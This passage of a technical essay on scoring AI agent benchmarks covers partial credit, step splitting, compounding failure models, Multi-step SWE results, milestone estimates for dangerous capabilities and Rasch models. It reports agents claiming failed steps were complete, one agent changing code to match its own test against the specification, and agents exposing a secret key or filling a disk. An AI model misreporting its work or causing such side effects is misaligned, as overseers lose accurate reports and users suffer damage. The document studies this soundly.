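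*OSWorld 2.0* reports a similar pair of models. When both could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The completion gap is only five or six tasks out of 108, so it is weaker evidence than its contrast with the partial scores might suggest.

A small difference in partial score can accompany a large difference in completed tasks. In the benchmark paper's comparison of the strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was only about five points higher than GPT-5.5's, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, more than 1.5 times as many as GPT-5.5. It also wrote about six times as many tokens per task. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that extra computation raises partial scores rather than completion rates, but the comparison can't isolate the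 effect of computation because the models differ.

The largest reversal is in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested models as orchestrators, which divide a request into pieces and assign them to specialist agents. One task has four steps: identify a film, find its director, find the director's year of birth and add the film to a playlist. An orchestrator that gets only the year wrong completes three of the four steps but fails the task.

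Zhu and colleagues pool the steps of all tasks to calculate a step success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.8% of the steps and 29.3% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 53.3% of the steps and 44.1% of the tasks. Two things could explain why Sonnet completed more steps but fewer tasks. Its errors may have been spread over more tasks, since four missed steps cause more failures when each is in a different task. Sonnet may also have done better on the longer tasks, which count for more when steps are pooled. Also reporting the average of the tasks' individual step success rates would help separate these explanations.

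### The case for partial credit

The strongest practical reason for partial credit is that success rates are uninformative when agents almost never succeed. Six of the seven configurations tested on KNOWS completed no tasks, but their step fractions ranged from 13.6% to 46.7%. A developer could raise one of these agents from 20% to 40% of the steps and still see a success rate of zero.

Ma and colleagues made the same argument with two small models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. But this wider gap is useful only if the steps measure ability fairly. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the progress rate separated agents less well than the success rate did. GPT-4 scored 76.5% for progress and a much weaker model, Lemur-70b, scored 71.8%, while their success rates were 39.0% and 11.6%.

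Partial credit can also help developers find where an agent stops. Gan and colleagues point out that without it, an agent scores zero whether it never finds the right page, completes most requirements, or finds the right answer but gives it in the wrong format. These failures need different fixes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often failed to issue the command that ends a task. A developer who saw only the success rates might have concluded that the larger model was worse at the work itself.

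Developers also need the result of each step, because a single percentage doesn't show where a run failed. An agent that completes 50% of the steps may stop halfway through every task, or complete half the tasks and never start the others. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, despite their similar partial scores. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) has separate steps for finding the right input and for calculating the result correctly, so that opening the wrong file isn't mistaken for an arithmetic error.

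### Unfinished work can be worthless or harmful

Users usually want a finished result, and completing 60% of the steps may not give them 60% of its value. One of Comet's slideshows in KNOWS had a checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59, but the benchmark's makers judged it practically unusable because of its messy layout. The share of successful checkpoints was 0.14, which was a better guide to the slideshow's value.

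Defenders of partial credit can reply that it is meant to measure how far the agent got, not value to the user, and that the success rate can be reported beside it. Designers who want a single number that better reflects the user's view can give credit only for whole checkpoints, reserve part of the credit for full completion as Xu and colleagues do, or withhold credit for steps whose prerequisites failed, as Kerboua and colleagues do in WebArena-Pro. None of these rules fits every job, because a ten-row contact list is still useful with one entry missing, but a ten-digit account number is useless if only nine digits are correct.

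Harm is a more serious problem because an ordinary completion percentage can't go below zero, so an agent that does damage scores at least as well as one that does nothing. In one of Lai and colleagues' tasks, a project has an outdated next step, which the agent must remove before adding a corrected task and a calendar event. Agents often did only part of this and left the project in an inconsistent state. An agent that adds the new task without removing the old one earns partial credit but leaves the team with two conflicting instructions.

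An agent can also cause damage that the scored steps don't cover. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of its files. Another agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. *OSWorld 2.0* checks for such side effects on some of the tasks and reports them separately from the score. In Bank-World, Rupawalla instead sets the whole score to zero when the agent breaks a mandatory requirement, so an agent can't make up for an unauthorized payment with good paperwork. But a zero still counts the unauthorized payment as no worse than doing nothing, so it is still useful to count harmful outcomes separately.

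### Easy steps and arbitrary splits

Many tasks begin with steps that almost every agent completes, such as opening the right application. These steps raise every agent's score and leave less of the scale to separate agents on the hard steps. The high progress rates on WebShop suggest how misleading the resulting scores can be. Lemur-70b, for example, scored 71.8% there but failed nearly nine tasks in ten.

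Designers can give easy steps little or no weight, or leave them out. *OSWorld 2.0* checked that partial credit corresponded to meaningful progress rather than shallow intermediate states. Publishing the score of a very simple agent, such as one that only opens the required files, would also help show readers how many points take almost no skill to earn. Removing all the easy steps would go too far, because developers of weak agents then couldn't tell an agent that can't open the application from one that fails much later.

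How finely to split a task is also a matter of judgment. The wealth-management benchmark has three to five steps per task, while *OSWorld 2.0* averages more than 27. Splitting a task differently can change the score even if the agent does the same thing.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has to log in at the start of case E, and did so in all four runs. The designer now replaces this one step with three: opening the login page, entering the password and pressing the button. Case E has 12 steps instead of 10, and the agent completed 4, 3, 5 and 4 of them instead of 2, 1, 3 and 2. The scores change as follows:

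| Measure | Login as one step | Login as three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of case E | 20% | 33.3% |
| Average over cases | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Average over steps | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |

In general, splitting a completed step into m parts raises a partly completed run's score from k/n to (k + m − 1)/(n + m − 1), while splitting a step the agent never began lowers it to k/(n + m − 1). If the designer had instead split one of case E's unstarted steps into three, the case would have scored 16.7% and the average over cases would have fallen to 71.7%.

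Splitting a step can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent completes three of ten steps and another completes four. If the designer splits a step that only the first agent completed into three, the first agent now has five of twelve and the second has four. If both agents had completed that step, the second would still lead, but by one step in twelve instead of one in ten.

Even when every step has equal weight, the designer chooses how much each part of a task counts by deciding how to split it into steps. In the example, splitting the login step into three raised logging in from a tenth of case E's score to a quarter. The designer could prevent this by dividing the original step's weight among its parts, so that each login step counts for a third of an ordinary step and completing all three earns what logging in earned before.

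Researchers have tried several ways to make the split less arbitrary. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for automatically writing checklists and linking each item to a quotation from the task's instructions and to the benchmark's own executable checks. These links help exclude steps that the task never required, but they don't determine how many steps to make of one requirement, since three items could quote the same sentence. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people independently completed each task and checked that the steps covered the main work with balanced weights. Ma and colleagues replaced the subgoals of an existing benchmark, ScienceWorld, because they found them too sparse and too unevenly weighted.

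Splitting a task into very few steps also causes problems. The wealth-management benchmark paper says that TheAgentCompany's tasks often have fewer than three steps, each worth many points, and that this obscures where runs fail and makes scores vary more. The claim about variation is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently. In that case, with equally weighted steps and a 50% chance of completing each one, the standard deviation of a run's score is 35 percentage points for two steps and 22 for five. But if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, as they do when all depend on finding the right file, splitting the task more finely reduces the variation much less.

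Splitting a step into smaller ones can change an agent's completion percentage, but it doesn't change the success rate if completing the original step requires completing all of its parts. Completion percentages are therefore safest for comparing agents on the same version of a benchmark, with the same steps and weights, and the success rate should appear beside them.

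## How success at each step adds up to success on the task

Two agents can complete the same percentage of steps but have very different task success rates, because the missed steps may be concentrated in a few runs or spread over many. Predicting one rate from the other requires an assumption about how missed steps are distributed across runs.

### Independent steps

The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same probability p of completing every step, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of completing all n steps is then:

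success = pⁿ

An agent that completes 98% of its steps would finish a 30-step task 54.5% of the time. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is:

n = ln s / ln p

| Chance of completing a step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 30 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 4.2% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 13.5 |
| 98% | 81.7% | 54.5% | 34.3 |
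| 99% | 90.4% | 74.0% | 69.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 692.8 |

When p is close to 1, the last column is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Improving from 99% to 99.5% per step raises the half-success length from 69 steps to 138, but a test of single steps shows a gain of only half a percentage point.

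In the worked example, the formula gives a success rate of 8.0%, but the agent succeeded in 50% of its runs. The 8.0% comes from raising the share of all steps the agent completed, 63.3%, to the power of each case's length and averaging over the five cases.

Most of the gap comes from differences between cases. Using each case's own completion rate (100% for A, 90% for B and so on) instead of the pooled rate gives a predicted success rate of 39.8%. As with pass^k, a mix of easy and hard cases produces more successes than equally hard cases with the same average completion rate. The other ten points come from failed steps that fell in the same runs. In case B, for example, the agent missed two steps in one run and none in the other three. If failures were independent, the two misses would more often have fallen in separate runs, and both runs would have failed.

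### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant during a run. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

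Qwen3-32B did best among the seven small and medium-sized models. It was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Three much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but they became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and it shows that the length of the history isn't the only problem. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far,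 so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now run on models of this kind, so it may matter less for them than the main experiment suggests. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed agent runs, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark. But they acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective.

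*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula more directly by varying the number of steps in four kinds of artificial task. The nine models were fairly old or small, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, pⁿ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold.

The curve that assumes independent steps can describe results poorly, even though it fit best of the three. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain of links and has to inspect each one to find the next. If the steps were independent, doubling the number of links would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of its runs with 8 links, so independence predicts about 76% with 16, but the actual rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where independence predicts 45%. Across the longer runs, accuracy on single steps dropped from 58% in the first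 third to 44% in the last.

Mittal also uses an average step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates for real benchmarks, getting 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. These figures can't come from that average alone, since 0.61⁸ is 1.9%.

The two experiments gave opposite results on whether shortening the history helps. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent turns, while Mittal found that a shortened history made success fall faster. The running-total task is unusually well suited to a shortened history, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

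### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of independent steps to time. His data came from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute of this human time, provided it hasn't failed already. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this risk the hazard. With a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length t is:

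success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The formula works without dividing the task into steps, because it gives the same chance of completing one 60-minute task as of completing six 10-minute tasks in a row.

If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), and 99% of the time on tasks about 1/70 as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%, while a constant hazard predicts about three times shorter. Ord found the fit good enough for a curve with only one adjustable number, and offered the constant hazard as a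 starting assumption rather than an exact law.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves, which have a second parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

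Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose that an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step in half of its tasks and a 50% chance in the other half. It completes the first step in 70% of all tasks. Of the runs that get this far, 76% complete the second step, and of those, 81% complete the third. The agent seems to improve because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, even though its chance of completing a step stays the same throughout each task.

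*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't distinguish between these explanations. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 could come from tasks in which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how much the tasks differ.

Repeated runs of the same task can help. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. The probability that both short runs succeed, which is pass^2, should therefore equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so pass^2 on one-hour tasks should be higher than the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls, it should be lower. For Weibull curves, the exact relationship is:

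pass^2 at length t = success rate at length 2^(1/k) · t

If k is 2, for example, pass^2 on one-hour tasks equals the success rate on tasks of about 85 minutes.

Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear case of a falling hazard. No model's 95% confidence interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, comparisons between runs started at different times put the whole interval below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on which tasks were included. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 with all tasks included, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

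The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that long tasks aren't inherently harder per minute than short ones, and that a long task resembles a short one that continues. We can't check these assumptions with METR's data, because it has no task in several lengths. A k above 1 could mean that errors build up during a run, or just that difficulty grows faster than human time. Ord's conclusion that the hazard falls is therefore unsupported, but Zhao's results don't establish that it rises.

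### Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on realistic software engineering steps. It has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one body of code, for a total of 574 steps. Each step is a complete engineering request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it to 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. Every step after the first starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, so the agent has to work with its earlier design decisions and mistakes.

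The tasks fall into four families:

- In optimization tasks, the agent speeds up one part of a software library after another without changing its output.
- In feature tasks, it adds the capabilities of successive releases of a real project.
- In version-upgrade tasks such as the Lua one, it follows successive versions of a standard or tool.
- In migration tasks, it moves an old project to newer frameworks while preserving its behaviour.

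Each step has its own verifier. Where possible, the designers built it from the same specification or reference software that the instructions point to. Most verifiers also retest what earlier steps required. An optimization step passes only if the output is correct and the code runs faster than the designers' own solution. The run continues after a failed step, and the agent can repair its earlier work.

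Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. The last column below gives the expected success rate on a task of eight steps, the median length, if the steps succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Model | Steps passed | Runs that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once (pass@4) | Predicted by p⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
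| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% | 0.07% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% | 0.04% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% | 0.03% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% | under 0.01% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% | under 0.01% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% | under 0.01% |

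Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. The models ran in different harnesses, so the table compares combinations of model and harness. Opus's lead over Fable is well within the margin of error.

Across all models, agents solved 15.0% of their optimization runs, 13.9% of migration runs, 5.1% of feature runs and 2.9% of version-upgrade runs. The number of steps explains part of the difference, since feature tasks average 10.8 steps and optimization tasks 6.3. But agents solved version-upgrade tasks much less often than migration tasks, even though version-upgrade tasks average slightly fewer steps (7.8). Fable's results were the most uneven. It solved 45.8% of its optimization runs, more than any other model, but only 1.3% of its version-upgrade runs.

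Zeng and colleagues also tracked the share of runs that had passed every step so far. For Opus, this share was 54.7% during the first fifth of a task's steps and 19.2% by the final fifth. For Grok, it fell from 13.1% to 1.4%. Every model's share fell most sharply between the first and second fifths. Those steps weren't necessarily unusually hard, because even a constant failure rate removes the most runs at the start, when the most remain.

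### Testing the formulas on Multi-step SWE

Assuming that steps succeed independently gives predictions that are far off for every model. For Opus, the predicted share of runs that solve an eight-step task is 1.1%. Applying the formula to the actual length of each of the 69 tasks raises the prediction to 2.1%, because many tasks have only five or six steps and are easier to finish. The observed rate was 18.5%.

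Success at different steps can be strongly correlated, as one task shows. The agent implements the software that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it through 14 versions of the rules. Only 3 of the 36 runs passed the thirteenth step, while between 6 and 16 passed each of the others. If the steps were independent, the chance of a run passing all 14 would be the product of their pass rates, about 1 in 31 million, yet three runs did so. The success rate can't be higher than the pass rate of the hardest step, and here the two were equal because all three runs that passed the thirteenth step also passed the other 13.

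A better model lets the result of each step depend on the one before. In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. If only the previous result matters, the steps form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. With a probability p₁ of passing the first step and a probability a of passing again after a pass:

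success over n steps = p₁ · aⁿ⁻¹

For eight steps and a = 0.702, the chain predicts a success rate of 8.4% if every run passes the first step. The observed rate for all nine models together was 8.7%, but the close match is misleading because the calculation ignores differences in task length and failures at the first step. Averaging the formula over the actual task lengths raises the maximum to 11.2%. Agents passed only 40.7% of the steps in the first fifth of each task, and using this figure for p₁ lowers the prediction to about 4.5%. That is only about half the observed rate, though still much closer to it than the prediction that assumes independent steps.

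Differences between tasks and models can explain the rest. Suppose that half of all runs pair a strong agent with an easy task and pass each step with a 90% chance, while the other half pass each step with a 10% chance. The steps within a run are independent, so no mistake ever affects later work. Pooling all the runs gives:

- 50% of steps passed;
- an 82% chance of passing after a pass and 18% after a failure;
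- a success rate of 21.5% over eight steps.

If the steps were independent, the predicted task success rate would be 0.4%, while the Markov chain predicts 12.5%. The chain's prediction is too low because it uses only the result of the last step. A run that has passed five steps in a row is almost certainly one of the good runs, but the chain gives it the same chance of passing the next step as a run that has just passed its first.

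The same pattern appears in the real data. Over all models, the share of runs on track fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of the steps to 9.0% in the last fifth. On an eight-step task, those fifths are about six steps apart, so roughly 80% of the runs still on track stayed on track at each further step. This is well above the 70.2% for steps after any single pass. Both figures are rough, but a mixture of good and bad runs would produce a difference in this direction.

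At most part of the gap between 70.2% and 14.1% therefore comes from agents building on faulty code. Some of it reflects easy tasks and strong agents, and some comes from the verifiers, because a defect that the agent leaves in place can fail the retests in every later step. To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues propose starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones and comparing the pass rates, but they leave this to future work.

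Researchers can also use more detailed chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that sorts an agent's actions into a few states, such as planning or reading a tool result. It counts how often the agent moves from each state to every other, or to final success or failure, and uses these counts to calculate the probability of eventual success. It then checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. If they do, a simple chain is unsuitable. On constructed traces held out from fitting, the software's predicted success rates were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. It has not yet been tested on real runs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

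### Stopping early and reporting success

Agents had time to repair more of their work than they did. Only 12% of failed steps in Multi-step SWE ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed and left more than an hour unused. A model's passing and failing attempts at the same step took about the same amount of time.

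Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agents' final messages without seeing the verifier's result. The agents' messages after failed steps were:

| Final message | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reported the step complete and named no problem | 52% |
| Named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

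Agents also reported completion without naming a problem in 73% of the steps that passed. Because failures were more common than passes, the verifier still rejected 57% of the steps with such a report, compared with 65% of all steps, so the report is only weak evidence of a pass. Opus's reports were the most useful. It failed 26% of the steps it reported as complete, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok, the figures were 82% and 86%.

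Many of the false reports seem to have been honest mistakes, because the agents had tested their work against their own understanding of the instructions. In a web page layout task, Fable's program passed every visible test but incorrectly handled floats, one kind of page element. Two of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the verifier's hidden tests. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program's behaviour. But some agents had seen evidence of a defect and dismissed it. In one run, Qwen reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although its specification gave the correct order.

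### When one failure blocks everything after it

In Multi-step SWE, a failed step makes later success less likely but still possible. In some other workflows, a failed step reduces the chance of later success more. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse records of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The analysis had five steps: combine 12 annual files, identify reappointments, calculate reappointment rates for each department and year, fit a regression, and draw a chart. They requested either one program for the whole analysis in a single prompt, or a separate program for each step in five prompts. Each model made ten attempts with each prompting method at each of four settings for the randomness of the output, for 480 attempts in all.

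The models generally finished more often with a single prompt than when the work was split into five. The difference was largest for Gemini Flash 3, which completed 100% of its single-prompt attempts and none of its five-prompt attempts. In the five-prompt attempts, the program for the second step always looked for its input file in the wrong place, so steps 3 to 5 had no input and never ran. GPT-5-mini also did worse with five prompts, but by less, with 33 of its 40 attempts reaching a valid regression.

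Gemini Flash 3 completed only one of the five steps, but it wasn't necessarily bad at the other four. Its failure at the second step prevented a fair test of the last three, and a one-line correction might have been enough to finish the whole analysis. The models also had no chance to see the error message and try again, as an agent normally would. The study therefore shows that one failure can block the rest of a workflow, but not how often this would happen to an agent that can correct itself.

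An error at one step can also affect later steps without stopping the run. Cui and Alexander compared the output with a person's analysis and found the lowest agreement at steps 2 and 3, where the models had to decide how to sort records and handle missing values. These choices changed the data that went into the regression and produced distinct clusters of results. In most attempts, the regression showed no significant relationship between a department's number of appointments and its reappointment rate, but a few single-prompt attempts produced estimates that could have led to the opposite conclusion. Nearly all the attempts would have passed a check that the program ran and produced a file of the right form.

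### Estimating success that nobody has observed

If an agent fails every run of a task, its true chance of success could be one in fifty or one in a million. The difference matters when the task tests for a dangerous ability, such as whether an agent could spread copies of itself, since someone might let it try thousands of times. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state in which all the earlier milestones are complete, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the results:

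P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given M₁ to Mₙ₋₁)

Each factor in this product is conditional on the earlier milestones being complete, so the product, unlike pⁿ, doesn't require milestones to be independent or equally hard. It still requires that every successful run reaches all the milestones in the given order, and that the prepared states resemble those the agent would have reached by itself.

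When the assumptions hold, the method gives a much more precise estimate for the same amount of computing. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 5% chance of success, so the chance of completing the task is 0.25%. A hundred full runs will probably include no successes, and only about five will pass the first milestone. A hundred attempts at each milestone give an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of the estimate from full runs.

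Milestones can produce a very low estimate of task success from failures alone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues assumed that every possible success rate for a milestone was equally likely, updated that assumption with the ten failures, and combined the results for the four milestones. Their upper limit for the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. If a model had failed 40 full runs, the same kind of calculation would give an upper limit of about 1 in 12. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the agent must get past four separate obstacles.

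Phuong and colleagues first run the whole task and use the success rate if it is above zero. Otherwise they use milestones. If the agent never reaches a milestone, an expert helps it by choosing among several next actions the model has generated, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them. The further down the list the expert has to go, the lower the estimated chance of success. As a last resort, they calculate the probability that the model would produce one particular human-written solution. This estimate can be far too low because it ignores every other way to succeed.

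Other researchers checked the milestone method in 2024 on ten small tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They repeated each task and each milestone 100 times. At first, they counted a full run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer to every milestone in order. They then counted any run with the right final answer. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

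| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Success rate, all milestones in order | Success rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |
| Sales data | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Refrigerant volumes | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
| Program modification | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |

The true success rate was above the upper limit on only one of the ten tasks under the strict rule, but on seven when only the final answer counted. Agents often reached the answer without passing every milestone in order, and the estimate left out these successes.

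The prepared states caused errors too. In the program-modification task, only 7 of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the programs they produced were poor. Starting the second milestone from these programs gave the estimate of 0.1%. Starting it from a human-written program instead raised the estimate to 4.3%, although the true rate was 1% even under the strict rule.

The expert fallback did worse because each action halves the estimated chance of success, even if the expert always accepts the model's first suggestion. Ten trivial actions therefore divide the estimate by about a thousand. On the repeated-doubling task, which the agent completed 96% of the time, the estimate was 0.4%.

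Underestimating is worse than overestimating when the estimate serves as an upper limit on a dangerous ability, because people may rely on that limit when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The milestone method is most trustworthy for tasks with only one practical route, where each milestone requires the result of the one before. Open-ended work such as building a website has many routes, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one that the designers left out.

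## What the hardest test cases do to the result

In the worked example, the agent missed 47 steps over its four full runs. Of these, 32 were in case E, the only case it never finished. How much one such case lowers the score depends on the formula. Removing case E, or case A, which the agent always solved, changes the three scores as follows:

| Cases included | Success rate | Average over cases | Average over steps |
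|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 50% | 72.4% | 63.3% |
| Without E | 62.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Without A | 37.5% | 65.5% | 58.0% |
| Without A and E | 50% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Removing case E changes the average over steps the most, by almost 20 points, because this average weights cases by length and case E has 10 of the benchmark's 32 steps.

If no agent ever solves a case, removing it from a benchmark of N cases multiplies every agent's success rate by N/(N − 1). The ranking stays the same. The gaps between agents and the run-to-run noise grow by the same factor, so the comparison takes less compute but is no more reliable. The example agent's full runs scored 80%, 40%, 40% and 40%, and without case E they would score 100%, 50%, 50% and 50%.

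But removing such a case can change a ranking based on completion percentages. Suppose a second agent averages 80% on cases A to D and completes 60% of the steps in case E. It beats the first agent 76% to 72.4% when case E is included, but loses 80% to 85.5% when it is removed.

### Four ways to measure difficulty

A test case's difficulty is how unlikely a given group of agents or people is to complete it. Benchmark designers estimate it from the number of steps, an expert's rating, the time a skilled person needs, or the results of many agents.

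The number of steps is the easiest measure of difficulty to get, but it depends on how the designer split the task, and two tasks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about problem size. Its 107 tasks come from operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and staff schedules, where a small problem with subtle rules can be harder than a large one that fits a standard formulation.

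They therefore rated every task in six respects when they built it, including the strategy needed to solve it, how tightly its constraints interact and how much data it has. When they compared these ratings with eight agents' failures, the structure of the mathematical formulation had the most consistent link to failure. The amount of data mattered more for some model families than for others. Their statistical method didn't allow negative effects, so they could not have found that any of the six factors made tasks easier.

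ORAgentBench also divides its tasks into easy, medium and hard. These levels predicted the results fairly well, since 12 of the 14 agents passed a larger share of the easy tasks than of the medium ones. The exceptions were Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed 31.3% of the easy tasks and 43.9% of the medium ones. Nearly all the agents had only one full run, so part of this may be noise.

The time a skilled person needs costs more to measure, but outsiders understand the unit. The results of many agents are the most direct evidence of which cases are hard for agents. But these results depend on which agents tried each case, so *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues against using the average failure rate. If only the weakest agents try one case, only the strongest try another, and half of each group fails, both cases have a failure rate of 50%, but the second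 is harder.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which comes from the statistics of school and aptitude tests, solves this problem by estimating the ability of every agent and the difficulty of every case together. The probability that an agent solves a case in one run is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by about 2.72. For two agents with abilities of 1 and −1, the formula gives:

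| Difficulty of the case | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 |
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22.2 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 |

The agents differ by two units of ability in every row, but detecting this difference on the hardest case would take thousands of runs. The Fisher information measures how much can be learned about ability from one run, and in this model it equals P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when the agent has a 50% chance of success, 0.0475 when it has a 5% chance, and almost zero when it nearly always fails or succeeds. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a version of this formula to reduce the computation needed for evaluation. After each result, its method updates the estimate of a new agent's ability, then picks the task with the highest expected information.

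Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (*Agent Psychometrics*, 2026) fitted the model to published results from four programming benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO). Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many language models and harnesses do. Ge and colleagues therefore treated an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its harness's ability, which let them put all four benchmarks on one scale. They also predicted the difficulty of new tasks from material such as the issue text, the reference solution and the tests. These predictions beat a baseline that used each agent's average success rate as its prediction for every task.

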